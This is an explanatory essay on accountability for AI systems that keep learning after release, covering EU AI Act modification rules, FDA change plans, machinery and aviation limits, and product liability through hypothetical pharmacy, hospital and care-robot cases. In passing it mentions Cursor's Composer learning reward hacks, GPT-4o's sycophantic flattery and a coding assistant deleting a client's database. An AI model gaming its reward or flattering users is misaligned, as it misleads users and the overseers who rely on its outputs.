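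The excuse fails in the second customer's case. The developer was changing a system that gave medical information, so it should have counted the safety warnings after each update. This is tracing, but the developer only needed to foresee that an update might damage something important, not that the warnings would disappear. For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, failing to check would breach the developer's duty from the first day, even if no customer ever fell ill.

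Blaming the company doesn't settle who inside it failed. An engineer who asked for the check and was overruled deserves much less blame than the manager who refused. If the engineers thought the pharmacists were checking, and the pharmacists thought the engineers were, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility. The remedy is to make a named person responsible for the check. If the pharmacy had run the loop and chosen the reward itself, most of the blame would shift to it.

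On Kiener's view, both customers can demand an explanation from both companies, though the explanation to the first customer may be brief. The companies also have to restore an earlier checkpoint, find other people who received incomplete answers, and warn them.

Compensation is the hardest part to settle by looking for fault. The two customers may be equally ill, and both only asked an ordinary question, but if payment depended on blame, only the second would be paid. Both companies earned money from the assistant and could have insured against its mistakes, which is a good reason for them to pay the first customer too. Strict liability, a legal rule that requires payment without proof of fault, can require this even though the developer could not have foreseen the first illness.

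## When does learning turn an approved system into a new one?

In the pharmacy's case, a weekly count of missing warnings would probably have protected the second customer, and a regulator can demand such a check before anyone falls ill. But self-learning systems fit badly into the usual system of safety regulation, in which a manufacturer tests a product, records the results and sells copies of the version it tested. If the product keeps changing its own parameters, those records soon describe a version that nobody uses any more. Without further approvals, the first one would soon mean little. But requiring a new approval for every update would stop most learning, because an assessment can take months and Cursor updates Composer every five hours.

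The usual compromise is to approve the learning in advance. The developer describes how the system may change, sets limits, and shows that versions within those limits will be acceptable. The EU AI Act and American rules for medical devices allow this. European rules for machinery and aircraft are more restrictive.

### The AI Act's test

The Act's rules on modification apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. For recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems,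 the provider carries out this assessment itself, so an "approved" system can be one that only its provider has assessed.

Learning has little effect on the legal status of other systems. The European Commission writes in its answers to common questions that "in principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications." A coding assistant or a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk by learning. Composer's reward hacks and GPT-4o's flattery would not have required a new conformity assessment, no matter how much the behaviour had changed.

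For a high-risk system, the main test is in Article 3(23) of the AI Act, which Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the system as new. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment even if the modified system never leaves the organisation that already uses it.

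Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, a change in its performance is not a substantial modification as long as the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the change. A statement that "the system will improve with use" would hardly be enough, because it gives an assessor nothing to test. A statement that the system may retrain monthly on new applications, provided its error rate on a fixed set of cases stays below 5 percent, would be much closer to being enough.

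The wording leaves some doubt about whether small changes count. Under Article 3(23), a change counts if it affects compliance, while the recital refers to changes that "may affect" it. Almost any retraining may affect accuracy. It is also unclear whether an improvement can count. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, the test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, so a change that only made a product safer would normally not count. The Act's definition has no such condition. Schnurr suggests using the Blue Guide's approach, so that fear of a new assessment would not deter providers from making improvements.

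The exception removes the need for a new assessment, but the system must still meet the requirements. Suppose a provider predicts that learning will make its system less accurate for older applicants, writes this down and releases the system anyway. The provider foresaw the change, but the system may still break the rules on accuracy and bias.

One of those rules, *Article 15*, is specifically about learning. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's later inputs. Suppose a recruitment tool chooses 60 applicants from one group and 40 from another, although the groups are equal in size and ability. The employer hires them all, and half the hires from each group do well. The records now contain 30 successful hires from one group and 20 from the other. If the tool learns from these totals, it will favor the first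 group because it chose more people from that group before. The applicants it turned down produce no data that could correct it. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing success rates instead of totals, or by choosing some applicants at random.

### Who becomes the provider?

Under *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. So does a company that gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. An operator that chooses a new reward and releases the resulting checkpoint can therefore take on the developer's legal duties as well as its control over the system (see the earlier table of powers).

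The original provider still has to help the new one. Since amendments in 2026, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. An insurer that retrains a supplier's model to assess applicants for health insurance could therefore ask the supplier what earlier customers' training had damaged. But the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that a separate duty, to agree with providers of high-risk systems on what assistance they will get, has no such exemption, so it is unclear how much the statement would protect a supplier whose system becomes a component of another.

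Schnurr finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. The provider might therefore not learn that a customer has retrained its product until something goes wrong.

Article 25 assumes that somebody makes the modification. That person is easy to identify when an engineer starts a training run, but harder when a device learns on a customer's site and passes a limit without anyone doing anything unusual. The developer wrote the update rule, and the operator only used the device. The most natural reading is that ordinary use is not modification, so the developer remains the provider and has to deal with the unplanned change. An operator that switched off a limit, or deliberately fed the device unsuitable data, would find it harder to argue that it had not modified the system.

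### A recruitment tool that learns

Schnurr's paper begins with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Because the system's purpose, data and functions have changed, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider, unless the original assessment covered these changes.

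Schnurr then changes one thing at a time, and the answers become less clear:

- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises, without changing the software.
- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor supplied.
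- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

The regular retraining is closest to a learning loop. If the vendor's assessment covered retraining on this kind of data and set limits on differences between groups, the new version can count as a predetermined change. If the assessment covered only the original checkpoint, the same retraining could make the retailer a provider. Two retailers could therefore have different legal duties after identical updates, depending on what their vendors' assessments covered.

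Providers therefore have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how much the first assessment should cover. A vendor that assesses a wide range of future versions pays more at the start, but its customers can then retrain the system without becoming providers, and the vendor remains responsible for the product. Assessing only one version saves the vendor money but leaves any customer that retrains the system to arrange a new assessment. If the vendor runs the learning loop itself, a narrow assessment costs it more later, because it has to repeat the work whenever the system changes in an unplanned way.

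The retailer should therefore check what the assessment covers before signing the contract. If the assessment is narrow, a cheap tool could become expensive the first time it is retrained. The retailer would also have to document a learning method it did not design, using whatever the vendor agreed or was obliged to hand over.

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation whose corporate members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. All three companies supported or contributed to the series in which it appeared, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. Schnurr's recommendation that routine updates should not normally require reassessment would suit such companies. But he also proposes periodic checks on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which the companies may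 like less.

### Four hospital systems and one update

A change to one system can also alter the behaviour of others. In Schnurr's hospital example, System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests anaesthetic doses. On the ward, System C monitors the patient's vital signs and sets stricter alarm limits for patients whom System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. Four vendors supply the systems, and each system has passed its own assessment.

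The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. Suppose, using invented numbers, that System A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150 that way. System C will apply looser alarm limits to the 50 who are no longer rated high-risk, although nobody has changed System C. Its vendor tested those limits with the old ratings, and some of the 50 may now deteriorate for longer before an alarm sounds.

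Each vendor can correctly say that its own product complies. The hospital connected the systems and can see the whole chain, but it may not know that a routine update changed the meaning of "high-risk". Schnurr says the relevant rules in the Act are those on written agreements between suppliers and on monitoring after release, and calls for guidance on how to apply them here.

A learning loop would make this harder. If System A updated every week, System C's vendor would be testing against a version that would soon change. The hospital could keep a fixed set of old patient records, run them through the whole chain after each update, and count how many alarms appeared, disappeared or came later. That would test the combination patients depend on, which four separate assessments do not.

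Companies such as Cursor and OpenAI routinely run A/B tests of updates on live users. The Act exempts much research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. If the system is high-risk, a regulator could treat a live A/B test either as testing, which has its own rules on registration, oversight and consent, or as the release of a modified system. Schnurr notes that the exception for predetermined learning may determine which of these applies. A hospital that wants to run a frozen version beside a learning one on real patients should establish which rules apply before it starts.

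### The dates and the missing guidance

Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

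One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of the Commission's notice, lists them among the documents due in 2026, but they do not seem to have appeared by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is seeking comments on another item on that list, a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but mentions no guidelines on modification.

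The definition is more urgent because some systems will already be on the market when the rules begin. The Commission explains that the Act will cover an existing high-risk system only if someone significantly modifies it, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. A vendor could release a self-learning recruitment tool in November 2027 and argue for years that its weekly updates were ordinary operation. The parties to a dispute would then be arguing over whether the high-risk rules applied at all. The vendor would also have no initial assessment under the Act that others could use to check what it had planned.

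Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right for an agent with no saved versions and no fixed tests, since its provider could not show that today's version was accurate or that its risk controls still worked. But it need not rule out every system whose individual updates are hard to explain, because, as earlier sections showed, a developer can often prove that behaviour changed, and restore an older checkpoint, without knowing which users' feedback caused the change.

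### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Such a model may have no single intended purpose and no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a changed model with under the test for high-risk systems. The Act itself does not specify how much a company must change someone else's model before it becomes the provider of a new one.

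In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission proposed that a modification normally creates a new model in law if it takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. The Commission measures computing power in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. If the original took 900 units, the threshold would be 300. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses one third of a fixed amount instead. A company that crosses the threshold becomes the new model's provider, but its duties cover only its modification. For example, it must document the additional training and the data it used.

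Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold, and would probably be the provider of a new general-purpose model. This assumes that a model specialised in programming is still general enough to count as one.

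The estimate is uncertain because Robinson gave a rough share and no count of operations, and Cursor may not have counted compute the way the Commission does. The figure also covers Composer 2 as a whole. Cursor has not published the compute used for each of the updates it makes every five hours, which are the part of training where Composer learns from users.

Those updates might never reach the threshold individually. If each used one ten-thousandth of the original model's compute, it would take more than 3,300 of them, or almost two years of continuous updating, to add up to a third. That total would matter only if a regulator counted the updates together, in which case a routine update could change Cursor's legal position.

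Compute is easy to count, but it measures the effort put into training and is a poor measure of how a model behaves. A small change in the reward can make a model flatter people or ask needless questions after very little training, while a long and expensive run might barely change how the model treats users or how safe it is. The compute threshold can help decide who should document a model, but it can't show whether a learning system has become dangerous, and staying below it isn't evidence that a system hasn't drifted.

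### Change plans for American medical devices

The United States has more experience of approving changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024.

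A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It also states whether software or people will implement each change, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site. The FDA expects the changes to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test.

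The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the collection and separation of training and test data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must reach, and how the manufacturer will release it and inform users. If a version fails, the manufacturer does not release it.

The impact assessment then compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of several changes. This combined effect matters for a learning system because updates that are harmless separately can cause problems together.

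The plan for a program that looks for signs of lung cancer on scans, for example, might let the manufacturer retrain it twice a year on scans from additional hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 92 percent of the cancers in a sealed set of test scans and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of the healthy ones. It would also have to meet a minimum for each make of scanner, so a version that found 95 percent of the cancers overall but missed the minimum for one make would fail. The manufacturer would need to go back to the FDA if it wanted the program to look for heart disease as well, because that is a new use.

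Such plans are still uncommon, so approved learning remains unusual even where the law allows it. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their products often enough to make a plan worthwhile. Others may struggle to specify useful changes years ahead.

Having a plan also doesn't mean that a device learns by itself. Most of the process the guidance describes resembles retraining by the developer. The guidance allows plans to include automatic changes, but no authorised device is publicly known to retrain a neural network on patients' data and put the result into use without anyone checking it. When the FDA first proposed change plans in 2019, it said the AI devices it had authorised until then were typically locked.

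Some simpler devices adapt unattended. The iLet, a Beta Bionics insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the patient's weight and keeps adjusting its doses to that person's glucose readings, without an engineer approving each adjustment. Before clearing the pump, the FDA could examine the rule for making adjustments and evidence of how patients fared when the pump used it. Because the pump adapts to one patient at a time and controls a quantity that a sensor measures every few minutes, its designers can test the range of its behaviour far more thoroughly than a chatbot's developer could.

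### Machinery and aircraft

A machine that learns unsafe behaviour can seriously injure someone before a monitoring team notices the change. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, therefore sets stricter limits on learning. Schnurr points out that its list of safety components includes those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers must submit these components to an independent assessment body, whereas the vendor of a recruitment tool can assess its own product.

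The regulation allows machines to learn, but only within limits that the manufacturer sets in its risk assessment. A machine must not go beyond its defined task or the space it is meant to move in. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. For example, a warehouse robot may learn a better way to grip boxes, but it may not learn to slow down later when a person approaches so that it can move more boxes per hour, even if nobody has been hurt.

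Engineers can put the robot's maximum speed and stopping distance in a separate controller that learning never alters. This resembles the payment limit in an earlier section, which was also kept outside the model. The approach works best for harms that sensors can detect, such as excessive speed or force, and no comparable controller exists for fairness in recruitment.

A memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly explains that, under the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery with AI in it. The Commission will write them into the Machinery Regulation instead. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the deadline as 2 August 2028 and says that, in principle, manufacturers will avoid two separate assessments for one machine. EUROGIP cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. Until then, the existing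 limits on self-evolving behaviour are the main protection specific to machines that learn.

Aviation regulators are more cautious still. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. It covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and excludes online learning. A company that wanted to certify an aircraft system that learned in flight would have no established guidance to follow, although the exclusion is not a permanent ban. The Omnibus did not create a way to certify such a system either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes its change to aviation law as a technical correction.

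An aircraft system can still benefit from experience. Its developer can collect data from thousands of flights, retrain the model on the ground, test it and seek approval for the new version. Passengers wait longer for improvements, but every aircraft with that version has the same parameters, and investigators know which model was running. The delay seems worth accepting for a system that could contribute to a crash, but not for a music app, whose worst mistakes waste a few minutes of a listener's time.

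### How wide should a plan be?

One objection to approving changes in advance is that the plan may be so broad that it allows almost any drift, or so narrow that it forbids the learning that made the system useful. A version of the recruitment tool shows that both can happen.

Suppose that, at its assessment, the tool shortlists 20 percent of male applicants and 19 percent of equally qualified female applicants. The women's rate is 95 percent of the men's. A broad plan might allow any version that keeps this ratio at 80 percent or higher. The women's rate could then fall from 19 to 16 percent without a new assessment, and 300 fewer of every 10,000 women would be shortlisted.

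A narrow plan might set the limit at 93 percent. If the provider checks each version on 1,000 new male and 1,000 new female applicants, chance alone will put the measured figure below 93 percent about four times in ten, even if the tool has not changed. The provider would keep stopping a system that was working as planned, and might soon look for reasons to ignore the limit.

With 20,000 applicants of each sex, the provider could set the limit at 90 percent. An unchanged tool would then fail about once in 200 checks, and a check would almost certainly catch a tool whose true figure had dropped to 85 percent. How much change a plan should allow therefore depends partly on how much evidence the provider can collect. A large recruitment platform can justify frequent updates within tight limits, but a firm with 500 applicants a year has too little data for that and would do better to retrain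 rarely or use a locked system.

The plan should also set narrow limits on changes in results that matter to people, such as missed cancers, unfair rejections or late alarms. It doesn't need to restrict how far individual parameters move. It should measure changes in results against the version that passed the original assessment, because measuring against each new version would let small losses accumulate. Schnurr's periodic check would catch some of the problems these limits miss.

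This answers much of the objection for harms that the provider has thought of, but less of it for other harms. For example, a change plan built around OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o would have approved the sycophantic update. Providers therefore also need a rule that if users report a serious problem the plan doesn't mention, the learning stops until someone has investigated. There is a good argument that the Act's exception for learning would not cover such a problem, because it was neither foreseen nor predetermined.

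Much then depends on who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's limits before it authorises the device, and can refuse a plan that is too vague. An independent body will do something similar for a self-evolving safety component. A vendor of recruitment software, by contrast, writes and assesses its own plan, then decides whether later versions have stayed within it. A regulator can examine the file afterwards, but by then the tool may have rejected thousands of people. The objection that broad plans allow systems to drift is therefore strongest for the Annex III systems whose providers do their own assessments, and the Commission's guidelines would be most useful for those systems.

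## Who pays under European law when a learned behaviour causes harm?

A learning system can injure someone even while it stays within its approved limits, and safety approval does not compensate the victim. EU law provides compensation mainly by holding manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024; Directive (EU) 2024/2853) extends this rule to software, including systems that keep learning. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The customer who fell ill in the pharmacy assistant's first week, before any check could have caught the fault, might therefore have a claim.

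The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the date from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs anything released earlier, so a self-learning system released in November 2026 starts under the old rules. If it later changes so much that the law treats it as a new product, the new rules should apply.

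### Software as a product

Under the 1985 directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive lists it as one. According to recital 13, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

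Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, which makes it difficult to apply the rules to chatbots. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) gives the example of someone with a fever who asks a chatbot for medical advice, and concludes that the maker of the phone or computer would not be liable. That is surely right, but the liability of the chatbot's developer is less clear. The developer could argue that bad advice is information, like a wrong sentence in an e-book. The patient could reply that the program producing the advice is software with an unsafe design.

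The pharmacy assistant that stopped warning people about alcohol would raise the same question, and the directive doesn't settle it. Izquierdo Grau seems inclined to exclude chatbots offered as a cloud service from the directive. That is hard to reconcile with recital 13, which expressly includes software supplied as a service.

### When is a learning product defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release (Article 7(2)(c)).

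The ability to learn is not a defect in itself. In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council write that people can legitimately expect a product's algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. They add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals only guide the interpretation of the binding articles, so a claimant still has to show a defect. But recital 32 makes it very difficult for a manufacturer to argue that no one is at fault for unexpected behaviour and so no one has to pay for the harm. Adding many warnings won't help the manufacturer either, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe.

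It is less clear how safe a learning product has to be. Izquierdo Grau reports two proposals from other Spanish scholars. Atienza Navarro would ask whether the product's ability to learn makes it substantially less risky than a person doing the same job. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro would ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative to avoid or reduce the dangerous behaviour.

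The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a care robot injures 2 people in every 100,000 lifts and human carers injure 5. The robot would probably pass the first test, but it would fail the second if a cheap limit on its pulling force would have prevented both injuries. The second test seems closer to recital 32, which concerns how the manufacturer designed the software. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep improving a robot that is already safer than human carers.

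Izquierdo Grau also argues that Article 7(2)(c) should apply specifically to generative AI, because other AI products cannot change their characteristics after sale. This is a mistake, because "generative" describes what a model produces, such as text or images, not whether its parameters change. Most large language models are generative but have fixed parameters after release. The iLet insulin pump, Lyft's dispatch system and ByteDance's Monolith all adapt in use, though none of them is generative.

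He describes generative systems as "those that keep learning from their environment", so he wants to distinguish products that change after release from those that don't. That distinction is sound, and Article 7 already draws it without mentioning generative AI. A court that took his label literally could overlook an insulin pump's ability to learn, while looking for that ability in a chatbot whose model is fixed at release. The effect of this mistake would be limited, since Article 7 lets courts consider all the circumstances. The words "acquire new features" may even cover a chatbot with a fixed model if its stored memory changes how it behaves.

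### Control and the manufacturer's defences

Much of the directive depends on "manufacturer's control", which Article 4(5) defines broadly. A manufacturer has control if it updates or modifies the product itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control for as long as it is able to supply software updates. A company that can still update its robots therefore controls them in law, even if it never checks on them after the sale. Under recital 18, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible.

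Courts normally judge a product's safety as of the day it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, courts use the day the control ended instead, under Article 7(2)(e). If a robot was still receiving updates when it hurt someone, the manufacturer still controlled it and can't rely on how well it behaved when new.

Article 11 lists the defences, and two matter most for learning systems. The first is that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms. Without this exception, a developer whose system learned something bad from its users would have had an obvious defence.

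The second is the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't escape liability because it didn't know about a published testing method. Recital 52 refers to the whole period of the manufacturer's control, which suggests that the standard includes knowledge available in the robot's third year, not only at its launch.

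The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which leaves less room for Matthias's argument that a developer cannot predict what a machine will learn. Many learned faults show up in a suitable test even if nobody predicted them. The defence is more likely to succeed for faults that no known method could reveal. It is less clear whether it covers very rare faults. A company might need ten million simulated lifts to find one, which would be expensive but possible, and the directive has no exception for tests that cost too much.

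Countries can also restrict this defence. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A company could therefore have to pay for a fault in Finland but avoid liability for the same fault in Germany.

### A home-care robot in its third year

Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling a robot that helps people out of their chairs. At first it pulls dangerously hard in 1 of every 100,000 lifts. In its third year it learns that a quick jerk gets people to their feet sooner, and the rate of dangerous pulls rises to 1 in 1,000. The robot dislocates the shoulder of a care company's client, whose treatment and extra care cost €90,000.

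**The maker runs the learning loop.** It collects data from all its robots and sends them a new checkpoint every month. This is the easiest case for the client, because the maker supplied the software that made the robot less safe than people can expect. The maker can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, and it would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the jerk, since a force sensor would have measured it.

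The manufacturer also cannot reduce the payment by blaming the people whose behaviour taught the robot. Under Article 13, if the product was defective, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone they are responsible for, can reduce it. So a company in Microsoft's position after Tay could not use the directive to make its users pay part of the compensation.

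The care company only used the robot, so it is not liable under the directive. The client could still sue the company under national law, for example for ignoring earlier complaints.

**The care company trains the robot with permission.** To fit in more visits per day, the care company uses the maker's training tool to reward lifts that take less than 20 seconds. The maker's contract allows this. Because the maker authorised it, the modification remains within the maker's control, and the maker is liable for the resulting defect even though it didn't choose the reward.

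The liability of the company that did choose it is less certain. Article 8(2) treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but only if they do so outside the original manufacturer's control. The client would instead have to argue that the new parameters are a software component and that the care company developed them. Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product. This is a reasonable reading, since a component can be intangible, but the directive doesn't address retrained parameters directly.

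If the argument succeeds, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the client can collect the full €90,000 from either. If the care company is bankrupt, the maker pays everything. Otherwise, the maker could try to recover some of the money from the care company afterwards under national law. If the argument fails, the maker would have to rely on its contract or some other national rule. The maker should therefore consider what it is agreeing to before it lets customers write their own rewards.

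**The care company trains the robot without permission.** Suppose the contract forbids retraining, and the care company bypasses the lock. If the change is substantial, Article 8(2) can make the care company the manufacturer of the modified robot. If safety law has its own test for a substantial change, as the AI Act does, that test applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new, different or greater hazard. Training the robot for speed until it jerks people's arms would probably meet both conditions.

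Article 8(2) applies to the care company only if it also put the modified robot on the market or into service. The company might object that it just went on using a robot it owned. But under Recital 40, if a software update or "the continuous learning of an AI system" substantially modifies a product, the law should treat the modified product as reaching the market when the change happens.

The maker still has control of the robot under part of Article 4(5) because it can still send updates. Read literally, that provision would mean that nobody could modify a connected robot outside its maker's control, and Article 8(2) would hardly apply to such products. It is more sensible to ask who made or authorised the particular modification, which is how recitals 39 and 50 describe control.

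On that approach, the maker can argue that the defect arose later, from software it neither supplied nor approved. It may still be liable if the robot was defective from the start, for instance because it had no independent limit on force and any retraining could make it dangerous. The care company changed the weights, but it is not liable as a manufacturer if it proves that the harm came from a part its training did not affect, such as a worn joint.

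Liability therefore depends more on what the maker permitted than on who wrote the reward. In the earlier discussion of who could have prevented the harm, by contrast, the choice of reward weighed heavily against an operator. The legal approach is practical for the client, who can sue the maker whose name is on the robot without first finding out who trained it.

### Evidence and presumptions

The client needs to show only that the robot was unsafe and that this caused the injury, not which lifts taught it to jerk. This mostly removes the problem of tracing a behaviour to particular feedback, though the problem may return if the two companies argue about how to share the cost.

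Even so, the maker holds the best evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. In the robot case, the client could ask for the checkpoint in use that day, the reward code and reports of similar injuries. The court can require the maker to present this material clearly, which may mean compiling a new document. It must also keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, so the client might have to let an independent expert examine the weights in private.

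Article 10 lets courts presume a defect in several situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm. If the robot exceeded the limits on learning in the Machinery Regulation, this could help the client considerably.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

The maker may have no logs to hand over because it never kept any. But if the law required the robot to record its operation and the robot had no means of doing so, this counts under recital 46 as a breach of a safety rule, which again leads to a presumption of defect.

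Another presumption, especially useful for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove. The client then only has to show that the defect or causal role is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the client doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult. The maker can contest all these presumptions, for instance by replaying the lift and showing that the robot's force stayed within safe limits. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the "excessive difficulties" threshold easier to meet, although the directive does not clearly allow countries to vary it.

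### Ten years from when?

A claimant has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Article 17 also sets a final limit on the right to compensation, which normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

For a robot released in March 2027, the right to claim compensation ends in March 2037. If the robot learns a dangerous new movement in 2036 and hurts someone in 2038, that person is too late to claim, unless the learning counts as a substantial modification. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, which would give the person until 2046.

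This can reverse the parties' usual positions. If a customer has retrained a robot without permission, the maker wants the court to find a substantial modification, because the customer then counts as a manufacturer. But the maker wants the court to find that its own eleven-year-old robot has hardly changed, so that the liability period has not restarted. A maker that described the learning in advance, so that safety law does not treat it as substantial, may also have prevented that learning from restarting the period.

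Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed ten-year limit suits learning products badly, and he proposes starting the period when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The problem he identifies is real, but his solution would require changing the law, because Article 17 names the dates on which the period starts and the end of control isn't one of them. His rule could also encourage manufacturers to stop supplying safety updates early to start the ten years sooner. He accepts that the present limit may often be long enough, because technology becomes obsolete quickly.

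The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform, suggested a narrower exception that legislators did not adopt. As Izquierdo Grau describes it, the ten-year limit would not have applied to damage from machine learning unless the manufacturer proved that the defect was already in the product when it was released.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. A client whose shoulder injury keeps them from working can claim lost income, because the loss follows from the injury.

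The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. A customer who loses money because the online shop's model closes their account has no claim under it, and neither does a driver who pays more for petrol because pricing programs have learned to avoid competition. Recital 24 also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy as grounds for a claim on their own. An applicant whom a drifting recruitment tool rejects unfairly can't claim under the directive. A programmer whose coding assistant deletes a client's database can't claim for the data either.

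These omissions matter because many documented self-learning systems work in software and commerce, where they are more likely to make people lose money or opportunities than to injure them. Victims may have claims under contract, data protection or discrimination law, but they do not get the directive's combination of strict liability and easier proof.

### Claims against a careless operator

The directive usually does not cover an operator that only uses a system, so anyone harmed has to rely on national law. The EU has no common rules for fault-based claims about AI (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The robot's client would generally have to prove that the care company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

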